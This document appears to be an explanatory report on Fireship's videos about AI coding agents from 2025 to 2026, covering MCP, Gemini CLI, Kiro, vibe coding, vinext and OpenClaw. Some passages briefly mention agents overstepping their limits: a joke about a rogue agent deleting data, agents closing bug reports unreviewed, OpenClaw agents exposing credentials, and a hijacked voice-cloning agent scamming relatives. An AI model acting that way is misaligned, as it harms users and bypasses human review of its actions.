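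An MCP server can offer an AI "resources", which it can only read, and "tools", which carry out actions. In the demonstration, the resources let Claude look up the horses' profiles and pictures, so it could say which horses were single. A tool let it pair two horses and record the match in the real database. The server checked the format of each request before acting on it, and Claude needed the user's permission to make the change.

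Root access means unlimited control of a machine, but Claude could do only what Fireship had written a resource or tool for, such as introducing two horses. The title made a fairly cautious design sound reckless, presumably to attract more programmers.

The check on a request's form can reject a match that names only one horse or has a word where a number should be, but it can't determine whether the two horses are a sensible pair or whether the user asked for a match at all.

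MCP's basic design has lasted. Gnosis Research Center's *MCP (Model Context Protocol)*, a university guide, still explains the standard in terms of tools and resources, and lists Claude Code and Cursor among the products that support it. The technical details have changed more. Fireship's server kept a permanent connection open to Claude, while the July 2026 version of MCP is "stateless", meaning that each request can be handled independently of the others. Willison called that version the most significant change to MCP since its launch.

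The chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind MCP, had predicted that AI would be writing virtually all code within a year. Fireship was enthusiastic about MCP but, in Medi's account, doubted this prediction and joked that a rogue agent would probably destroy millions of dollars' worth of data first, perhaps out of curiosity about the delete button. The permission step in the demonstration works only if the user reads the request before approving it, so anyone with Karpathy's habit of accepting everything would have approved such a deletion too.

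## Cursor's rivals and more independent agents, June 2025 to 2026

Google released its own command-line agent on 25 June 2025, four months after Claude Code. *Gemini CLI* (Mullen and Salva, 2025) presented it as a free, open-source way to use Google's Gemini models in the terminal. Fireship published *Google’s new CLI tool hits different…* (2025) five days later.

In the description, Fireship says the tool lets you "hand total control of your machine over to AI". This is much the same joke as "root access" in the MCP video, but closer to the truth. In that video, Claude could do only what Fireship's server allowed, such as matching two horses. An agent in the terminal can potentially run any command its user can, including one that deletes a folder or publishes unfinished code. Users keep most control only if they read each command before approving it.

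Fireship also asked how Google's tool differed from the others, and one difference was price. Willison reported that anyone with a personal Google account could make 1,000 free requests a day, while Claude Code cost its users about $6 a day on average. He had Gemini CLI list its own tools by reading its source code, which took just over 300,000 tokens. At Anthropic's price for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would have cost at least 90 cents. Willison couldn't yet tell whether Google might use people's inputs to improve its models, which is a serious risk for anyone working on an employer's private code.

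### Kiro, the "Cursor killer"

Amazon entered the market in July with Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude. Its developers, Swaminathan and Singh, began *Introducing Kiro* by criticizing vibe coding. Prompting an AI until an application works "feels like magic", they wrote, but leaves no record of what the AI assumed.

Amazon's remedy was "spec-driven development", in which Kiro turns a prompt into written requirements, then a design, then a list of tasks, before agents write the code. Suppose a library wants its readers to reserve books online. The requirements might state that readers can reserve a book only while someone else has it, and that they get it in the order they asked. The design describes how the website will store the queue, and the tasks divide the work into pieces such as the database, the reservation button and the email to the next reader.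 A librarian who wants teachers to jump the queue can add that to the requirements in one sentence, but if nobody notices the omission until the end, an agent may have to rewrite all three pieces.

In March, Fireship had advised vibe coders to act like product managers and divide the work into small steps. Kiro is a product built around the same approach. The method is excessive for correcting a spelling mistake, and a programmer who approves the specification without reading it is still vibe coding.

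Fireship published *AWS just released its Cursor killer…* (2025) on 16 July. In the description, Fireship asks whether AWS's Kiro can "really convince developers to switch" from Cursor and other editors, and promises first impressions and a direct comparison, but gives no verdict. Chaindesk's *AWS just released its Cursor killer…*, a machine-written summary that calls the product both "Kira" and "Curo", lists consistent code and easier teamwork as benefits but gives no verdict either. The claim that Kiro beat Cursor therefore appears only in the title, and Fireship used the word "killer" freely.

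According to Re Ferre, in *This is fine... (really)*, more than 100,000 developers used Kiro in the first week of its preview. That is Amazon's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of them stopped using their previous editor.

### What Fireship said about Cursor

Fireship's videos mostly mention Cursor as the product that others have to beat, or as a tool that viewers presumably already have, and none of these mentions is a review. In May 2025, when Microsoft open-sourced its Copilot assistant, Fireship told viewers they could now build their own "billion dollar competitor without going to prison", in a description that The Reflex reproduces. The joke may have been about Cursor's makers, who had built it from Microsoft's open-source editor VS Code, but Fireship didn't name them.

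In October 2025 Fireship apparently listed Cursor, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode as tools that programmers should be connecting to MCP servers. In March 2026, more than seven months after the "Cursor killer" video about Kiro, Fireship used Cursor to convert a website, according to Summify's *Cloudflare just slop forked Next.js…*, a machine-written summary.

### "How to make vibe coding not suck"

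Fireship gave its most considered verdict of 2025 on vibe coding on 14 October. In the video description, reproduced by LunarCrush, Fireship says AI coding "may be overhyped" but MCP is making it possible for "experienced devs to vibe code responsibly".

algieg's *How to make vibe coding not su*, an unofficial summary with a truncated title, gives more of the argument. Fireship contrasted Coding Garden, a programming channel that was giving up AI because it made the work less fun and less productive, with Nvidia, which reported large gains. Fireship also compared prompting to gambling. An early success is exciting, and then the programmer keeps paying for further attempts that don't work. Chaindesk's *How to make vibe coding not suck…* describes the same addictive cycle.

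Fireship's answer was a list of seven MCP servers, which give a coding agent better information and more ways to act. The clearest example is the server for Svelte, a toolkit for building web pages. Language models are much better at React and were also trained on a lot of code for older versions of Svelte, so they often make mistakes with the current version, Svelte 5.

To make a button that counts clicks in Svelte 5, a programmer writes `$state(0)`, which creates a count that starts at zero and updates on the page. An AI may instead write `useState(0)`, which is React's syntax and doesn't work in Svelte. With the MCP server, the agent can first look up the relevant page of Svelte's documentation. After writing the code, the agent sends it to an "autofixer", which examines the code without running it and reports the React expression as a mistake. The agent then corrects the code and can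 check it again.

This improves on Fireship's advice from March to stick to popular technology, because a programmer with the Svelte server has less need to choose a toolkit based on what the AI tends to use. But the autofixer can't check whether the button does what its user wanted. If the button adds two for every click and the code is valid Svelte, a person or a test still has to catch the mistake.

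Some of the other servers give an agent more power rather than better information. The one for Stripe, a payments company, can connect an agent to live data, and Fireship joked about accidental mass refunds. Others let an agent collect bug reports, fix the bugs and close the reports without anyone reviewing the changes. Most programmers would consider that irresponsible, and a programmer's experience does little to prevent mistakes if they never look at the changes. One recommended server came from Sentry, an error-tracking company that sponsored Fireship videos in July and November. It is also a sensible choice for finding faults in a running application.

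### Bun, bubbles and "code janitors"

In December 2025 Anthropic bought Bun, a fast program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic's own Claude Code already depended on Bun to run. Fireship covered the purchase on 5 December in "Anthropic just bought your favorite JS runtime", calling Bun "universally loved by developers" and promising to explain why the deal happened and "what their marriage might look like". The video's description links to the announcement, in which Anthropic also reported a $1 billion milestone for Claude Code.

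The risk in this story was about ownership, not an agent's work. Many programmers who use Bun have no interest in Claude and could reasonably wonder whose needs would now come first. The description hints at this concern but makes no prediction. In January 2026, Fireship published a "Bun in 100 Seconds" video with a plain list of technical topics and the usual enthusiasm.

That month Fireship also returned to programmers' jobs. In May 2025 it had joked that Google's conference would bring "the next new coding agents to make you obsolete". Its video "The unhinged world of tech in 2026", from 14 January, seems to have been more reassuring. According to machine-written summaries of the same title by WordSpike (2026) and Summify, Fireship said that AI was creating work for "code janitors", who clean up after it, and that large language models had reached a plateau. According to WordSpike, Fireship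 also said AI tools were not replacing human engineers and expected the hype to keep investment going for several more years.

The emphasis was very different five weeks later, in a video from 17 February. Summify's *How AI is breaking the SaaS business model*, an account of the video, says that coding agents can replace large amounts of human labour in software development, and gives OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 as examples. SaaS, or software as a service, usually means that a company pays a monthly fee for each employee who uses a program. If an agent can build a good enough replacement for the program, or do the work of several of those employees, the supplier loses fees.

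Both videos could be right, because a company might cancel a subscription and then need someone to repair the homemade substitute. A plateau in January is harder to reconcile with so much disruption from new models in February. Fireship may have changed its mind or exaggerated each video's theme.

### The "slop fork" of Next.js

On 2 March Fireship examined a much larger project by an agent. Vercel, a hosting company that competes with Cloudflare, makes Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare wanted Next.js websites to run easily on other companies' servers, so it had an AI write a new version called vinext. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source* reports that one engineer produced vinext in a week with OpenCode and Claude Opus 4.5, and estimates that the project would once have taken years of engineering time.

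According to Summify, the AI usage cost $1,100. Within a day, the new framework could produce pages on a server, and by the third day those pages were fully interactive in a browser. A year earlier, Devin had completed only three of Answer.AI's 20 much smaller tasks. Cloudflare's agent had the advantage of copying existing software, though, so its engineer could compare the copy's behaviour with the original's at any point.

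Fireship tried vinext on the website of its newsletter, Bytes. It used Cursor to install Cloudflare's migration agent, which changed the project's settings and renamed files to suit the new framework. Fireship found that the site built about five times faster, but that converting a site could leave many parts broken. It warned viewers not to treat its result as authoritative, and called Cloudflare's own measurements "trust me bro" benchmarks, a phrase it had also used about Grok 4.

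Vercel called vinext a "slop fork", reported security holes in it and said it was unfit for real use. Vercel had an obvious interest in saying so. The broken pieces Fireship described are better evidence that vinext was unfinished, although they don't confirm the security holes. According to Summify, the video's lesson was that programmers still need to understand computer science to judge code that an AI has written so quickly. That lesson also suited Brilliant, a regular Fireship sponsor whose algorithms course the video mentioned.

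### OpenClaw and the family printer

OpenClaw is a more independent agent and isn't only for programming. It runs day and night on the user's computer or a rented server and takes instructions through messaging apps. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, had to drop the name ClawdBot after Anthropic objected that it was too close to Claude.

Fireship's first video about OpenClaw, "The wild rise of OpenClaw", came out on 30 January 2026. In the description, reproduced in Video Highlight's *The wild rise of OpenClaw*, Fireship calls OpenClaw "the most hyped AI application of 2026" and says it "actually takes care of your everyday tasks". In the demonstration, according to Summify's *The wild rise of OpenClaw* (2026), Fireship asked for Microsoft's share price over Telegram, then had the agent watch the price and send an alert if it moved sharply. This worked, but ordinary finance apps have offered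 such alerts for years. The setup process first prompted users to read a document about security risks.

They had good reason to read it. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenClaw agents soon caused cost overruns and security breaches and exposed private credentials. Access to a person's email, calendar and files makes an agent both useful and dangerous. Willison (2026) noted that Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and planned to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation.

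Fireship's *I finally found a use case for OpenClaw…* appeared on 23 April 2026. In the description, Fireship recalls a "record number of security advisories" in January and says that a talk by Steinberger about fixing the vulnerabilities "convinced me to give it another shot". The "finally" in the title seems to conflict with the January claim about everyday tasks.

The new task was to answer relatives who wanted help with their computers and printers. BibiGPT's *I finally found a use case for OpenClaw…*, a machine-written summary, describes the setup. Fireship rented a server from Hostinger, installed OpenClaw, and wrote the agent's personality into a file called `soul.md`. Fireship then connected Telegram for messages and ElevenLabs, a speech service, to copy the narrator's voice. A relative could write about a broken printer and get a spoken answer that seemed to come from him. He described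 the benefit as "emotional detachment from your family at scale", according to a viewer's comment.

The agent did produce voice messages. BibiGPT claims that recipients couldn't tell the cloned voice from the real person's, but one viewer thought it was noticeably worse than the narration and joked that this was deliberate.

Running the agent on a rented server solves part of the security problem, because it keeps a misbehaving agent away from the files on a personal computer. But the agent still has the keys to the messaging and voice accounts. Anyone who took it over could ask a grandmother for money in her grandson's voice, using an account she is already used to getting messages from.

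Hostinger also sponsored the video, and had a promotional link in the January one. One viewer wrote, "Wow, an entire ad for Hostinger", and about 1,100 people liked the comment. Other viewers admired how smoothly the ad fitted in. The project required a server and the sponsor was selling one, so the video is poor evidence that Fireship had independently come to like OpenClaw.

### Longer tasks and the people who check them

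Agents took on far longer tasks over this period. In March 2025, the month of the "mind virus" video, the independent evaluator METR estimated that the best models could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Within a year, one Cloudflare engineer and an agent had produced vinext in a week. The two aren't directly comparable, because METR's models worked alone and the engineer could step in, but the difference is large. It is evidence against the October 2025 suggestion that AI coding might be overhyped, at least as a judgement of what agents can do, and against a plateau in January 2026. Fireship's advice to divide work into small steps is also dated, because the steps can be much bigger.

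METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Maintainers, who look after a software project, also care whether a change is readable and fits the rest of the code. In October 2026 Cognition, Devin's maker, launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them (accept them into the project). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That leaves much work for people who can recognise a bad change, which supports Fireship's view that responsible vibe coding was for experienced developers. The prediction of "code janitors" also looks better than the prediction of a plateau.

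Rachel Thomas's criticism of the vibe coding craze is more about pressure on people than the ability of agents, so better agents don't resolve it. A programmer with one of the quotas she described has a reason to accept code that a careful reviewer would reject, and a faster agent will produce more of that code. If the doubting students she wrote about give up computer science, fewer people will be able to tell which changes to reject.
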